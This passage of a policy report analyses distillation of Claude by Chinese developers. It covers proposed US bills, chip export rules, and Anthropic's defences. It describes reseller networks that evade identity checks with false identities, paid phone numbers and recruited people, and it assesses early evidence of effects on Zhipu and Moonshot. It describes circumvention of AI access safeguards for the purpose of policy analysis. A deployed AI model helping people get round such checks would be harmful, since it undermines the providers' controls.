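*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes several amendments. One would provide for an investigation of legal barriers to sharing information between labs, and another would stop federal agencies from using the listed companies' models. A third would declare that the listed companies had taken part in significant theft of trade secrets, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 law. This declaration would treat distillation as trade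 secret theft before courts have decided whether it is.

Hansen was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 in mid-November. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. If H.R. 8283 is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, have made their own proposal, and that a bipartisan bill would have NIST write guidance on distillation and bring companies together to discuss it. Other proposals would restrict what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the defence bill would ban many Chinese models from the Pentagon, including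 models that others had substantially derived from them. The accused developers would lose some customers under these bans, but the bans would not stop them from collecting Claude's answers.

### What Anthropic asked for

In February Anthropic asked for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies, policymakers and researchers around the world. It has received some of what it asked for. The government now publishes warnings and has told its agencies to work with the labs, but competition law still discourages the labs from working closely with one another.

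In its June letter to the Senate, Anthropic urged the government to "penalize bad behavior" and pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and answers to American investors and regulators. Nearly six months later, the government had announced no penalty against Alibaba or any other developer for distillation.

Anthropic has had more success on chip controls. It had long argued for tighter ones, and the November rule fits that argument. But many others had argued for the same thing, and the government said its concern was the diversion of chips to China.

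### Whether the measures can work

IAPS doubts that labs can solve the problem alone, because a distiller can move from one lab to another and loses little when caught. It therefore wants the government to restrict access to the chips a distiller needs next, by considering distillation when it licenses chip exports and regulates remote computing. IAPS wrote this in the spring, and the November rule has since partly met its request on remote computing.

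This can work only if the export controls keep advanced chips out of China. IAPS itself cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model there on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, despite American rules meant to block them.

Drawing on Qian's research for ChinaTalk, Uren describes a supply chain of people who help customers in China get access to the models by providing accounts, telephone numbers, payments and false identities. Some recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price.

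If he is right, penalties on developers would not close the market, because most of its customers are not connected to those developers. Uren thinks action against particular companies is more promising, but doubts that Washington will risk the wider trade relationship by taking it.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because resellers could go on supplying cheap access to Claude while a shortage of chips limits what Zhipu or Moonshot can do with the answers. Uren argues persuasively that the resellers are hard to shut down, but he wrote in July, before Anthropic introduced the defences it described in October. Those defences could hinder distillation without closing the market. If resellers' customers receive only summaries of Claude's reasoning, the logs that resellers sell are worth less to a developer, even though a student using Claude for homework may not notice the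 difference.

The first evidence of an effect appeared in late November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites people familiar with the matter who said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes developers under pressure from the labs and the Commerce Department.

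This is better evidence than a lab's praise of its own defences because it comes from people who know the developers' plans. It is still thin, because the claim about safeguards depends on one anonymous person, GLM-5.5 was only weeks late, and large models often miss their dates. Moonshot's figure is a forecast about a complete loss of access, which had not happened. Zhipu also released GLM-5.4 that same week and said the model's new design let it match models about three times its size.

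Prices would be a useful test of Uren's view. If identity checks and bans are working, the large discounts that resellers advertise should shrink. Researchers would also have to check whether the model on sale is really Claude and whether it still reveals as much of its reasoning.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to publish counts of distillation, made in the same way over the same months, to show whether distillers are only moving elsewhere. If the count fell at Anthropic but rose at Google, that would mean the campaigns had changed suppliers. A fall at all three would support the labs' claims, particularly if outside auditors had checked the method.

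ByteDance's progress could help separate the effect of the defences from that of the chip rule. The rule applies to any company headquartered in China, but defences against distillation should matter little to ByteDance if it really forbids distillation. If its new models fall behind as badly as Zhipu's during 2027, a chip shortage is the more likely cause. If only the developers accused of distillation fall behind, the labs' defences are probably more responsible, although ByteDance's greater wealth could also help it find chips that Zhipu cannot.
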